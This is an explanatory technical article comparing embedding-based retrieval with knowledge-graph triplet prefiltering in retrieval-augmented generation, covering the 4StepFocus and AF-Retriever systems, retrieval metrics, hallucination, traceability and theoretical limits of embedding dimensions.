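# Filtering answer candidates with knowledge-graph triplets before embedding retrieval: effects on accuracy, hallucination and traceability

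## Embedding retrieval, knowledge graphs and what is being compared

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches passages or facts from an outside source, and a language model answers a question with that material in its input. The program usually selects material whose meaning is similar to the question's. Some newer systems filter the candidates first. A language model rewrites the question as a few simple relations, and a program looks these up in a database of facts and discards every candidate that does not fit. The system then ranks the remaining candidates by similarity. The filter is intended to make answers more accurate, less often invented, and easier to trace to a source.

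The two approaches differ most on questions that mix a relation with a description. *STARK* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for this kind of retrieval, gives an example that a medical scientist might ask: which disease is associated with the PNPLA8 gene and presents with hypotonia (low muscle tone)? A correct answer has to meet both conditions. The link between the disease and the gene is a relation between two named things, which medical databases record individually. Low muscle tone is a symptom, so it is likely to appear in a written description of the disease.

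### What similarity search does with the question

Pure embedding retrieval starts by turning texts into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that a trained model computes from a text so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The system computes an embedding for every disease entry ahead of time. When the question arrives, it computes one more and compares. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

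$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

Here $q$ is the embedding of the question and $d$ is the embedding of an entry. The score is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system sorts all entries from highest to lowest score and returns the first $k$.

The formula gives one number for overall resemblance and does not check each condition separately, so a close match on one half of the question can make up for a complete miss on the other. In a toy example, three numbers represent each text. The first tracks PNPLA8, the second hypotonia and the third everything else (real embeddings have no such labeled slots). The question is (1, 1, 0). The right disease has a long entry that covers the gene, the symptom and much else, represented as (1, 1, 2). A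 wrong disease has a short entry about hypotonia and no link to the gene, represented as (0, 1, 0). The right disease scores $2/(\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{6})\approx 0.58$ and the wrong one scores $1/\sqrt{2}\approx 0.71$, so the wrong one ranks first.

Wu and colleagues describe a real query for papers on a certain topic from a certain institution. An OpenAI embedding model, text-embedding-ada-002, gave high scores to two papers that did not meet the institutional condition, because phrases such as "piezoelectric elements" recurred in their entries, notably in the lists of works they cited. The entries spelled out each paper's relations in words, so putting relational facts into the text does not solve the problem by itself, and here it added noise. This is a single hand-picked case, so it illustrates the mechanism but not how common it is.

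A common fix is a reranker, a model that reorders the top candidates using the question. In the same case, Claude 3, a language model from Anthropic, moved the two correct papers to the top. The rerankers that Wu and colleagues tested give each of the first 10 or 20 candidates a score between 0 and 1. They cannot promote an item that the similarity search left off the shortlist. Systems with a triplet filter often end with a reranker too, so anyone who compares them with similarity search alone attributes some of the reranker's effect to the filter.

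### Knowledge graphs and triplets

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network in which the nodes are entities, such as genes, diseases and drugs, and the edges are typed relations between them. Each fact is a triplet of head entity, relation and tail entity. The medical graph in the benchmark has about 129,000 nodes of ten types and 8.1 million edges of eighteen types.

The example question turns into triplets with a gap in them:

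- (*x*, associated with, PNPLA8)
- (*x*, presents with, hypotonia)

The unknown *x* is a variable, and the named entities are constants. The system first has to match each constant to the right node in the graph, a step known as entity linking. Names can be ambiguous. *Autofocus Retrieval* (Boer, Roth and Kramer, 2025) gives the example of "Mexico", which could mean the country or Mexico City. The filter then collects the diseases with an edge to PNPLA8 and those with an edge to hypotonia, and keeps the diseases that are in both sets.

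That works only if the graph has hypotonia edges. If the symptom appears only in text, the second triplet is useless as a filter, and the system has to search the text instead. Semi-structured knowledge bases allow for this by attaching documents to the nodes of a knowledge graph. Such a base consists of a graph $G=(V,E)$, with nodes $V$ and edges $E$, and a collection $D=\bigcup_{v\in V}D_v$, where $D_v$ holds the documents attached to node $v$. Wu and colleagues define the retrieval task as returning the nodes that meet the question's relational requirements in $G$ and whose documents meet its textual requirements. Boer and colleagues describe structured data as precise and open to exact queries, and text as broad and rich in context.

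### Filtering before or after the similarity search

Triplet filtering, in the strict sense, extracts triplets from the question, filters candidates through the graph, and ranks the remaining candidates by similarity, in that order. Boer, Koch and Kramer (2024) proposed it in *Harnessing the Power of Semi-Structured Knowledge and LLMs with Triplet-Based Prefiltering*, as part of a system named 4StepFocus, whose fourth step is a reranker. The system's successor, AF-Retriever, builds on the same idea.

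Other systems retrieve by embedding first and filter afterwards. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) presents HippoRAG 2, in which a language model extracts triplets from the stored passages in advance. When a question comes in, an embedding model compares the whole question with those triplets and fetches the closest ones. A language model then drops the triplets it judges irrelevant. The remaining triplets help to set the starting points for a graph search that ranks passages. If none remain, the system falls back on the passages with the highest similarity. The filter also differs in kind, because HippoRAG 2 relies on a language model's judgment of relevance, whereas 4StepFocus checks whether an edge exists. Good results for HippoRAG 2 are therefore weak evidence for triplet filtering in the strict sense.

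Database engineers face the same choice of order, between pre-filtering and post-filtering. *Benchmarking Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms on Transformer-based Embedding Vectors* (Iff, Brügger and colleagues, 2025) defines pre-filtering as finding all items that match a condition and then searching for the nearest neighbors among them. Post-filtering finds the nearest neighbors first and then discards those that do not match. The two would give identical results if the filter were exact and the search ranked every item, but they differ because a similarity search returns only a short list.

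How much the results of pre-filtering and post-filtering differ depends on selectivity, which Iff and colleagues define as the share of items that pass the filter. The medical graph holds 17,080 diseases. Suppose five of them have an edge to PNPLA8. If similarity were unrelated to that edge, the 100 most similar diseases would include on average 0.03 of the five, and post-filtering would almost always return nothing. The real odds are better because a disease's entry may well mention the gene. The problem remains for narrow conditions, however. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) describes post-filtering that returns fewer than $k$ items when few items pass the filter and passing has little to do with similarity. The remedies are to fetch more than $k$ items at the start or to keep fetching until $k$ of them pass.

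This literature takes the filter condition as given, as when a user explicitly asks for papers from 2015. A triplet filter's conditions instead depend on how a language model interprets the question. If that interpretation is wrong, pre-filtering can remove the right answer before the similarity search scores it.

### Accuracy

Retrieval benchmarks score a ranked list of items. Hit@k is the share of questions with at least one correct item among the first $k$ results. Recall@k is the share of all correct items that appear among the first $k$. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over all questions, of one divided by the rank of the first correct item. Wu and colleagues report Hit@1, Hit@5, Recall@20 and MRR.

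In an invented example, a question has three correct answers, A, B and C. Similarity search ranks seven items in the order X, A, Y, B, Z, W, C.

| Ranking | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Recall@5 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity alone: X, A, Y, B, Z, W, C | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Filter removes X and Y: A, B, Z, W, C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter removes X, Y and, by mistake, A: B, Z, W, C | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |

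In the last row, the filter removes a correct answer, but Hit@1 and the reciprocal rank are still perfect because B, which is also correct, moves up to take its place. Only recall falls. On questions with a single correct answer, the same mistake reduces every score to zero.

### Hallucination

Hallucination is a property of generated answers, which none of these metrics evaluates. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for confident, plausible falsehoods. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also includes plausible content that departs from the user's instructions. For RAG, the useful definition is an answer or claim stated as fact that is false or that the supplied evidence does not support. A claim can be false but fully supported, for example when a model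 faithfully repeats an outdated document.

For the PNPLA8 question, the retriever may return a disease that causes hypotonia but has no link to the gene, and the model may then name that disease. This is a retrieval error, which a triplet filter is designed to prevent. The retriever may instead return the right entry, and the model may add an age of onset that the entry does not give. This is an unsupported claim made from good evidence, and better filtering would not have prevented it. The model may also abstain by replying that it cannot tell. An abstention is not a hallucination, but an accuracy score still counts it as a failure.

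The treatment of abstentions can reverse the result of a comparison. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives figures for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The gpt-5-thinking-mini model answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini is slightly more accurate but makes nearly three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues describe how scoring can encourage guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses $L$ points, then a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p-(1-p)L$, which is positive only when $p>L/(1+L)$. Plain accuracy sets $L=0$, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

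Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, examined the link between evidence and answer directly. They called a context sufficient if it contained enough information for a plausible, definitive answer, and used a language model to sort responses into correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave wrong answers on a non-trivial share of questions with sufficient context. They also answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, in many cases probably from what they had learned in training. Retrieval also made them abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. These models are old, and the percentages should not be applied to current ones. Responses were graded against the benchmark's reference answers, so a response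 that correctly followed a source could count as a hallucination if the source and the reference disagreed.

Better retrieval scores are therefore indirect evidence about hallucination. A model with the right entry in its input can use it instead of guessing, so the system will plausibly hallucinate less. But the model can still answer incorrectly, so only a study that grades the answers can measure the effect.

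### Traceability

Traceability is the ability to follow an answer back to the stored facts and steps that produced it. Pure embedding retrieval offers some traceability, since the system can log which documents it fetched and their scores, but a score of 0.71 does not break down into conditions that a person could check. A triplet filter leaves a record of the triplets, the nodes it matched to the constants, and the edges by which each candidate passed. Boer and colleagues present this as a main advantage of 4StepFocus over methods that rely on embeddings alone, although they evaluated only retrieval and did not test whether anyone can use the record.

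Such a log records the steps and effectively proves why the filter removed a disease. The required edge was missing, and anyone can rerun the lookup to confirm this. The log does not prove how the language model reached its final answer, because the model may have produced the answer from its training and added the retrieved fact afterwards.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction for citations. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can cite a document that agrees without relying on it, and the output would look the same as if it had. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this way.

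Testing what caused an answer requires an intervention. *XGRAG* (2026) describes a procedure for graph-based RAG that alters one node or edge in the retrieved part of the graph, generates the answer again, and measures how much its meaning changes. A large change is evidence that the answer depended on that node or edge, but a small change is harder to interpret. Two edges may each be enough to support the answer, in which case altering them one at a time would make both look irrelevant.

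## How triplet filtering works, step by step

In 4StepFocus, Boer and colleagues add two steps before an existing pipeline. The first step writes triplets, and the second uses them to filter the answer candidates. The third and fourth steps, similarity search and reranking by a language model, come from Wu and colleagues. The output is a ranked list of entities, such as diseases or papers, rather than a written answer.

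### From a question to triplets

In the first step, the program gives a language model the question and lists of the graph's node and edge types. The model (GPT-4o in the 2024 experiments) returns a sequence of triplets and marks the target variable, which stands for the answer. Each head and tail must be a constant or a variable with one of the listed node types. The model has no access to the graph itself, so these lists are its only information about what the graph can express.

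Some questions need more than one variable. Suppose a user wants drugs that act on a gene associated with a disease D. The triplets are:

- (*x*, targets, *g*)
- (*g*, associated with, D)

Here *x*, the target variable, is a drug, and *g* is a gene. The user did not ask for the gene, but the program has to find it to get from the disease to the drug. Researchers call such questions multi-hop because the answer is several edges away from the entity named in the question.

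Before filtering, the program checks each triplet. It skips a triplet with constants at both ends, since there is nothing to fill in. If one end is a constant, the program looks for a node whose name or alias matches it exactly or nearly, and replaces the constant with that node. If no node matches, it discards the triplet. It leaves a triplet with two different variables unchanged.

This matching can fail in two ways. If the program finds no node for D, it drops the second triplet, and every drug that targets any gene passes. This leaves too many candidates, but the right answer is still among them. If the program matches D to the wrong disease, it still applies the second triplet, which can remove every right answer.

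### Intersecting the candidate sets

In the second step, the program keeps a set of possible nodes for each variable. At the start, the set holds every node of the variable's type. (The actual code does not build these full sets, to save resources.) The program then goes through the triplets and shrinks the sets until nothing changes:

```
FILTER(triplets, target)

  for each constant c:   S[c] ← { the node that matches c }
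  for each variable x:   S[x] ← all nodes of x's type

  repeat
      before ← copy of S
      for each triplet (h, r, t):
          if t is a variable:
              S[t] ← S[t] ∩ { v : an r-edge runs from some node in S[h] to v }
          if h is a variable:
              S[h] ← S[h] ∩ { u : an r-edge runs from u to some node in S[t] }
  until S = before

  return S[target]
```

The sign ∩ means intersection, which keeps only the nodes in both sets. The loop always ends because the sets are finite and can only shrink.

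A toy graph shows why one pass may not be enough. In this graph, drug A targets gene G1, drug B targets gene G2, and drug C has no target. Disease D has edges to genes G1 and G3.

| Stage | Drugs left for *x* | Genes left for *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C | G1, G2, G3 |
| Round 1, after (*x*, targets, *g*) | A, B | G1, G2 |
| Round 1, after (*g*, associated with, D) | A, B | G1 |
| Round 2, after (*x*, targets, *g*) | A | G1 |
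| Round 3 | A | G1 |

Drug B remains after the first round because the program checks it before using the disease to rule out G2. The program removes B in the second round and finds no further changes in the third. With the triplets in the opposite order, it would have reached the same result in one fewer round.

The pseudocode above corrects what looks like a printing error in the 2024 paper. For a triplet with two variables, the paper's listing first collects the nodes that the possible heads point to. Those nodes are possible tails, so the program should use them to narrow the tail set, but the listing uses them to narrow the head set. It then narrows the tail set with the nodes that point to the possible tails, which should narrow the head set. In the toy graph, following the listing would intersect drugs with genes and leave both sets empty.

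The appendix to the AF-Retriever paper repeats the swap, so it doesn't provide a correction. But the one-constant cases in the 2024 listing update the correct side. Boer and colleagues also give an example in which a triplet links authors to papers and the filter returns papers, which would be impossible under the printed version. The pseudocode here also searches all nodes for constants, whereas the 2024 listing searches only possible answers, which would exclude every institution in the graph of academic papers.

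The procedure looks at one triplet at a time, and this can let wrong candidates through when the triplets form a loop. Take a request for papers that cite another paper by the same author:

- (*a*, wrote, *p*)
- (*p*, cites, *q*)
- (*a*, wrote, *q*)

Suppose Ana wrote P1 and Q2, and Ben wrote P2 and Q1. P1 cites Q1, and P2 cites Q2. Neither P1 nor P2 cites a paper by its own author, so there is no right answer. Both still pass, because each has an author in the author set and cites a paper in the cited set, and each author has written one citing paper and one cited paper. A database that tested all three conditions together would return nothing. Such false matches cannot occur in a chain like the drug example, where every survivor belongs to a complete match.

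The program behind the 2024 results was also less strict than the pseudocode. It ignored the edge type when looking up a node's neighbors, because Boer and colleagues had found that restricting the type led to errors. One likely cause is that the language model picks a plausible edge type but the graph records the fact under a different one, so a strict lookup finds nothing. Ignoring the type avoids this problem but weakens the filter. For example, the medical graph has both "upregulates" and "downregulates" edges, and a lookup that ignores types returns neighbors connected by either, so later steps have to separate the candidates.

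### Ranking the survivors and filling the list

The third step ranks the surviving candidates by similarity to the question, using embeddings of each candidate's text and relations. In the fourth step, the language model reads up to 20 of the top candidates, along with background information from the knowledge base, and scores each one. A question can therefore take up to 21 model calls, one for the triplets and 20 for the scores.

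If more than 20 candidates survive the filter, the reranker receives the 20 with the highest similarity scores. If fewer survive, the program fills the remaining places with candidates that the graph does not support and always ranks them below those that passed. For example, if five diseases pass, the program adds 15 that did not. If nothing passes, all 20 places go to candidates from ordinary similarity search, and the filter has no effect on the result.

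The filter strongly affects the final ranking because candidates that pass always rank above those that don't. If the only disease that passes is wrong, it ranks first however poorly it fits the rest of the question. The correct disease can then rank second at best, so Hit@1 is 0 and the reciprocal rank is at most 1/2.

Boer and colleagues suspected a related problem in their product-search test, where the data include about 1,700 color nodes. When a user asks for something green, the program picks one color node, so products linked to "light green" fail the filter even though the user might have been happy with them. Boer and colleagues suggested using vector similarity in the filtering step as well, and followed this up in AF-Retriever.

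### AF-Retriever: writing a query without running it

Boer and colleagues released AF-Retriever as a preprint in 2025 and published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in May 2026. The name refers to a camera's autofocus, because the system narrows and widens the set of candidates. They illustrate its eight steps with one example, in which a user wants molecular biology research that "a Miami uni" produced in 2015.

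**Step 1** predicts the type of the answer. The language model receives the question and the node types (here paper, author, institution and field of study) and outputs "paper", which rules out every author and institution. This step is useful in the medical graph, where a node of any type can be an answer. In the benchmark's graphs of papers and products, only one type can be an answer, so the program can skip this step.

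In **step 2**, the model writes a query in Cypher, a common language for searching graph databases. For example, the Cypher fragment `(a:author)-[:wrote]->(p:paper)` describes an author with a "wrote" edge to a paper. The model receives the available node and edge types, the predicted answer type and one sample query. Language models can already write Cypher, so the prompt does not have to explain a custom format. Boer and colleagues found that even fairly small open models could write such queries.

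The prompt restricts the model to five Cypher keywords, forbids negation, "or" and quantifiers, and requires it to leave out anything that the listed types cannot express exactly. If a user asks for drugs that treat a disease but do not interact with another drug, the query should contain only the first condition. A later step has to handle the second.

**Step 3** extracts the useful parts of the query with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. For the Miami question, it produces three triplets:

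- (*a*, employed at, *i*)
- (*a*, wrote, *p*)
- (*p*, has field of study, *f*)

The target is the paper *p*, whose publication year must be 2015. The institution *i* has the name "Miami uni", and the field *f* has the name "molecular biology". The author *a* has no name because the user did not mention authors, but the language model had to add one because authors connect papers to institutions in this graph. The translation is slightly looser than the question because it applies the year to the paper and not to the author's employment. A paper from 2015 could therefore pass even if its author wrote it elsewhere and has an edge to a Miami university for some other period.

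AF-Retriever parses the Cypher query instead of running it. A database running the query would look for an institution named exactly "Miami uni" and would probably find none. AF-Retriever can extract the name and search for similar ones, a step language models usually cannot write into a Cypher query themselves. The parser can also discard invalid parts of a query and keep the rest, whereas a database might reject the whole query.

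### Finding the named entities

**Step 4** searches for nodes that could match each constant. In AF-Retriever, a constant is an entity with a name or title to search for, and everything else is a variable. The program embeds the name and ranks the graph's nodes by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the name's. For "Miami uni", the top three matches in the example are the University of Miami, Miami University and Miami Dade College. The experiments kept up to 100 matches for each constant.

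The embeddings for this search cover a node's own text but not its relations. Relations help in the final ranking because the question is partly about them, but they can mislead a search for a name because they add the names of neighboring nodes to a node's entry. Boer and colleagues found that including relations in these embeddings made results worse on the medical and academic graphs.

Other attributes work as strict conditions, so the program removes every paper from a year other than 2015. If the knowledge base lacks an attribute that the query gives for a constant, the program adds the attribute's text to the search string so it can still influence the similarity search.

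The program keeps several matches because the best one by name may be wrong in context. Boer and colleagues give the example of a paper by "J. Smith" in the journal *Nature*. Many researchers have that name, and the first match may never have published there, while the second or third has. The program can use the graph to identify the Smith the user means, because only some of the matches have the required edges.

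### Widening the search one step at a time

**Step 5** combines those matches with the triplets. It runs the same kind of set intersection as 4StepFocus, except that a constant can now stand for several nodes, and the intersection shrinks the constants' sets too. The program starts with only the best match for each constant. If too few candidates pass, it admits more matches and tries again:

```
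l ← 1
repeat
    for each constant: keep its l best matches
    candidates ← intersect all sets, as in FILTER
    l ← l^1.5 + 0.5
until there are at least k candidates, or l passes the limit
```

Here *k* is the number of candidates the reranker receives, which is 20 in the experiments. The limit on *l* is 100. The printed rule produces fractions and includes no rounding method. With rounding to the nearest whole number, *l* takes the values 1, 2, 3, 6, 15 and 59. The next value, 454, would exceed the limit.

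Each round multiplies *l* by roughly its own square root, so the steps are small at first and then become very large. This makes sense if the right node is usually among the first few matches. The program checks those in small steps and, if they fail, covers the rest in few rounds. Without the added 0.5, *l* would stay at 1, since 1 to any power is 1.

In the Miami example, the program first looks for 2015 papers by University of Miami authors on the topic that best matches "molecular biology", and finds none. In the second round, it also accepts Miami University, and several papers pass, including "RNA Transcription" and "Review on Ribosomes". A system that used only the first match would have returned nothing from the graph.

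However, the second round widens every constant, so it also admits a second field of study. The example does not show whether the papers got in because of the added institution or the added field. If it was the institution, the result may not be what the user wanted, because Miami University is in Oxford, Ohio. The program cannot check this because it tests only whether the name is similar and the edges exist.

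The stopping rule also loosens the filter, because the program keeps widening its search until it has 20 candidates. Suppose the best matches for the constants lead to three papers, all of them correct. The program will still add papers that depend on less and less likely readings of the names. The next step ranks all of these papers together by similarity and gives no extra weight to the three that fit the best matches. Many medical questions have only a few right answers, so on these the program will often search past the best matches even when they were right.

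Widening the match helps only with names, such as "Miami uni". It will not fix a query in which the language model wrote the wrong relation or left out a condition.

### Keeping places for unfiltered candidates

**Steps 6 and 7** select the *k* = 20 candidates that go to the reranker. Step 6 ranks the candidates from the graph by similarity to the question and keeps at most the top α*k*, rounded to a whole number. With the setting α at 2/3, the limit is 13. Step 7 fills the remaining places through an ordinary similarity search over all nodes of the predicted answer type, regardless of the triplets.

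The published algorithm leaves out of step 7 everything that passed the filter, so at least seven places always go to candidates that failed it or that the filter never tested. 4StepFocus used such candidates only when it ran short:

| Candidates that pass the filter | 4StepFocus: filtered + unfiltered | AF-Retriever: filtered + unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 20 | 0 + 20 |
| 5 | 5 + 15 | 5 + 15 |
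| 13 | 13 + 7 | 13 + 7 |
| 20 | 20 + 0 | 13 + 7 |
| 500 | 20 + 0 | 13 + 7 |

The two systems differ when many candidates pass the filter. If a wrong triplet lets through 500 diseases and removes the right one, 4StepFocus cannot recover it. AF-Retriever can, if the right disease is among the seven removed diseases most similar to the question. But when the filter was correct, bad candidates may replace seven good ones.

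The answer type predicted in step 1 also gives some protection against errors in the Cypher query. In the query used in step 5, the model sometimes writes a different type from the one it predicted. The unfiltered search in step 7 uses the original prediction, so it can still look among the right kind of node when the query contains the wrong type.

In the Miami example, the similarity search returns a paper named "Biodiversity in Miami" first. The title matches the question's place name, but nothing suggests that the paper concerns molecular biology or comes from a Miami university. The search also finds "RNA Transcription", which had passed the filter. (The published algorithm would have excluded that paper from step 7, so the example and the algorithm do not quite agree.)

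At α = 0, no candidates come from the graph, and the system is a similarity search with a reranker, except that it still restricts the answer type. At α = 1, candidates from the graph can fill all 20 places, as in 4StepFocus. Boer and colleagues chose 2/3 as the default without tuning it for each dataset.

### Three ways to rerank

**Step 8** puts the 20 candidates in their final order, which can improve Hit@1 but not Recall@20. The language model reads each candidate's attributes, documents and direct relations. It also reads some relations two edges away, but only where the first edge leads to a single node, which keeps the amount of text down. AF-Retriever offers three methods:

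| Method | Model calls for 20 candidates | What the model returns | What the method relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 20 | A score from 0 to 1 for one candidate | Scores from separate calls are comparable |
| Listwise | 1 | All 20 candidates in order | The model can handle 20 long entries at once |
| Pairwise | At most 69 | The better of two candidates | The model's preferences are consistent |

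4StepFocus used pointwise reranking, in which the model scores each candidate separately. The model may therefore give the same score to two candidates that differ in quality, or score one more generously than another for no good reason. The model calls are independent, however, so they can run at the same time.

In listwise reranking, the model receives all the candidates at once and returns a ranked list of their IDs. This takes a single call, but the prompt is long.

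The pairwise method builds the ranking by binary insertion. It compares each new candidate with the one in the middle of the list so far, then repeats the comparison in the upper half if the new candidate is better and in the lower half otherwise. The last of 20 candidates needs at most five comparisons, and all 20 together need at most 69. The method assumes that if the model ranks A above B and B above C, it would also rank A above C. A language model may not be that consistent, and one bad comparison early in an insertion can put a candidate in the wrong half of the list.

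Boer and colleagues used the pairwise method for their main results. If a prompt is too long for the model, the program first removes relations that involve none of the nodes it found for the question's other entities. If the prompt is still too long, the program removes all relations. The reranker then has only the text, so it can no longer check the relational part of the question.

For the Miami question, similarity had ranked "Review on Ribosomes" above "RNA Transcription". The reranker reverses them, and "RNA Transcription" becomes the first answer.

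### What changed between the two systems

The largest change is in how the systems match a name to nodes. 4StepFocus compared strings and chose one node, while AF-Retriever compares embeddings and can accept up to 100. Boer and colleagues had proposed this remedy for the green products, but it solves that problem only in part. If at least 20 products have an edge to "green", the first round supplies enough candidates and the program stops. The light green products then remain outside the filtered group and can reach the reranker only through the seven unfiltered places. Widening the match helps most when the first match leads to few or no results.

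Boer and colleagues also reduced the filter's influence on the final ranking. They added places for unfiltered candidates to limit the damage from errors in any one step, and they dropped 4StepFocus's rule that candidates with the required edges always rank above those without them. In AF-Retriever, the reranker orders both kinds in one list and can put either first. A wrong edge or a bad name match therefore does less harm, but a correct filter is also less able to keep a plausible wrong answer out of first place.

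AF-Retriever has a strict mode that enforces both node and edge types, and a lenient mode that accepts types with similar names. On the medical graph, however, enforcing only node types worked better than enforcing both. This is close to how 4StepFocus handled types. Boer and colleagues suggest that the similarity search makes up for the missing edge-type check, since the text it compares includes the relation types.

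4StepFocus used GPT-4o as its language model and text-embedding-ada-002 as its embedding model, while the main AF-Retriever experiments used GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and text-embedding-3-small. AF-Retriever scores higher on most of the benchmark's measures, but comparing the two systems directly does not show how much of the difference comes from the new steps and how much from the new models.

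The changes also affect traceability. In 4StepFocus, the record for an answer that passed the filter contains one matched node for each constant. For AF-Retriever, a useful record must also include which of several matches each answer depends on, such as Miami University or the University of Miami. An answer from the unfiltered places has no such record, because the program never found edges that satisfy the question's triplets. The system can label each answer with its source, but the labels in the worked example are wrong. "Review on Ribosomes" is marked as a result of both searches, although the paper in both lists is "RNA Transcription".

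## Theory: when a filter should beat similarity ranking

A filter helps when it removes a wrong candidate that similarity search would have ranked first, and it does harm when it removes the right one. We can roughly estimate both effects before any experiment by assuming a few error rates.

### How many answer sets an embedding can separate

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions (numbers per embedding) similarity search needs if users may ask for any set of $k$ documents out of $n$. A query embedding retrieves a set if it scores every document in the set above every document outside it, with a gap of at least $2\gamma$ to allow for noise. All embeddings have length 1. To retrieve every possible set of size $k$, the number of dimensions $d$ must satisfy

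$$d\ \ge\ \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The proof bounds how many query embeddings fit into the available space. For any two different sets of size $k$, some document $i$ is only in the first and some document $j$ is only in the second. The first set's query embedding must therefore score $i$ above $j$ by $2\gamma$, and the second's must score $j$ above $i$ by $2\gamma$, so the two embeddings are at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around all the query embeddings then do not overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius $1+\gamma$. Comparing volumes shows that there can be at most $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ query embeddings.

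With $\gamma=0.1$, the formula gives a minimum of 52 dimensions for a million documents and sets of ten, and 81 for the 129,000 nodes of the medical graph and sets of 20. Embeddings often have a thousand dimensions or more, so the theorem does not explain why similarity search would fail on a question like the PNPLA8 one.

Weller and colleagues also list much larger minimums, such as 3,296 dimensions for sets of 1,000 out of a million. At that set size, however, no number of dimensions can produce the required gap of 0.2. In *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval*, Wang, Yin and colleagues derived the largest possible gap, which approaches $1/\sqrt{k}$ when the number of documents $n$ is much larger than the set size $k$. For $k=1{,}000$, that is about 0.03. They also showed that if a gap of any size is enough, the number of dimensions needed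 depends only on $k$, not on $n$.

*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the largest possible gap takes a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(n/k)$, which grows very slowly with the size of the collection. The paper also revisits an experiment in which Weller and colleagues adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the right answers, with no text involved. They had extrapolated from small collections that 1,024 dimensions could separate all pairs among about 4 million documents, and 4,096 dimensions all pairs among about 250 million. With a different training objective, Bangachev and colleagues needed far fewer dimensions, close to the theoretical minimum of five for pairs and nearly independent of collection size. The extrapolated limits therefore seem to come largely from the training method.

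### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues built a dataset, LIMIT, to test real embedding models on many combinations of right answers. Each of its 50,000 short documents lists things an invented person likes. The 1,000 questions have the form "who likes X?", and each has exactly two right answers. All the right answers come from the same 46 documents, which form 1,035 possible pairs, so the questions cover nearly every pair.

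The embedding models did badly. According to *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, a summary of the study, the best of them, Promptriever, had a Recall@100 of 19%, and Google's Gemini Embeddings reached about 10%. BM25, a much older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the question, reached nearly 90%. ModernColBERT, a multi-vector model that keeps a small embedding for each word or word fragment and compares these individually, reached 65%.

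Too few dimensions cannot explain these failures. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the embeddings directly, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents, yet the best embedding model had a Recall@2 below 60% when searching only those documents. Training a model on similar questions barely helped, raising Recall@10 from near zero to at most 2.8%.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause on 20 datasets, including LIMIT. They kept the document embeddings fixed and used the right answers to compute a good query embedding for each question. These embeddings gave a recall of at least 95% on nearly all the datasets. Models that had to produce the query embedding from the question's text rarely exceeded 50%, even after training on examples from the same dataset. On LIMIT, one such model learned its training questions perfectly but had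 a recall of 6.8% on new ones, while a trained multi-vector model reached 99.8%. So good query embeddings usually exist, but the models do not learn to produce them. Wikum and colleagues caution that a different training set-up might narrow the difference.

A triplet filter looks up each condition and intersects the results, so it does not have to learn an embedding for each combination. With 1,000 stored conditions, it can answer all 499,500 questions that combine two of them. "Who likes apples?" becomes the triplet (*x*, likes, apples), and a graph of likes would return exactly the right people. Comparing this with embedding retrieval on LIMIT would be unfair, though, because someone would first have to turn the 50,000 documents into a graph.

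Triplets also record which relation goes with which entity. "Drugs that treat nausea and cause headaches" and "drugs that treat headaches and cause nausea" contain the same words. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) describes models that compare an image and a caption using one embedding for each. These models often do little better than chance when two captions differ only in which object has which color. Lo attributes this to how the models are trained and how their embeddings combine parts, rather than to a lack of dimensions. A strict filter would distinguish the two drug questions, but 4StepFocus would not, because it ignores edge types and passes any drug with edges to both symptoms.

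### What the dimension bound leaves out

The theorem covers retrieval with one embedding per text. Multi-vector models fall outside it, and BM25 avoids its limit in practice because it is equivalent to an embedding with one dimension per word. However, BM25 handles synonyms poorly. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items in the 46 documents with synonyms, its score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for the embedding model Qwen3. The string matching that 4StepFocus uses for constants has the same weakness, which is a good reason for AF-Retriever to match names by embedding.

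The theorem also does not cover rerankers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, received the 46 documents and all 1,000 questions in one prompt and answered every question correctly. But on the full collection, most of the right documents were not among the top 100 results, so a reranker that takes only 20 documents would rarely have received them.

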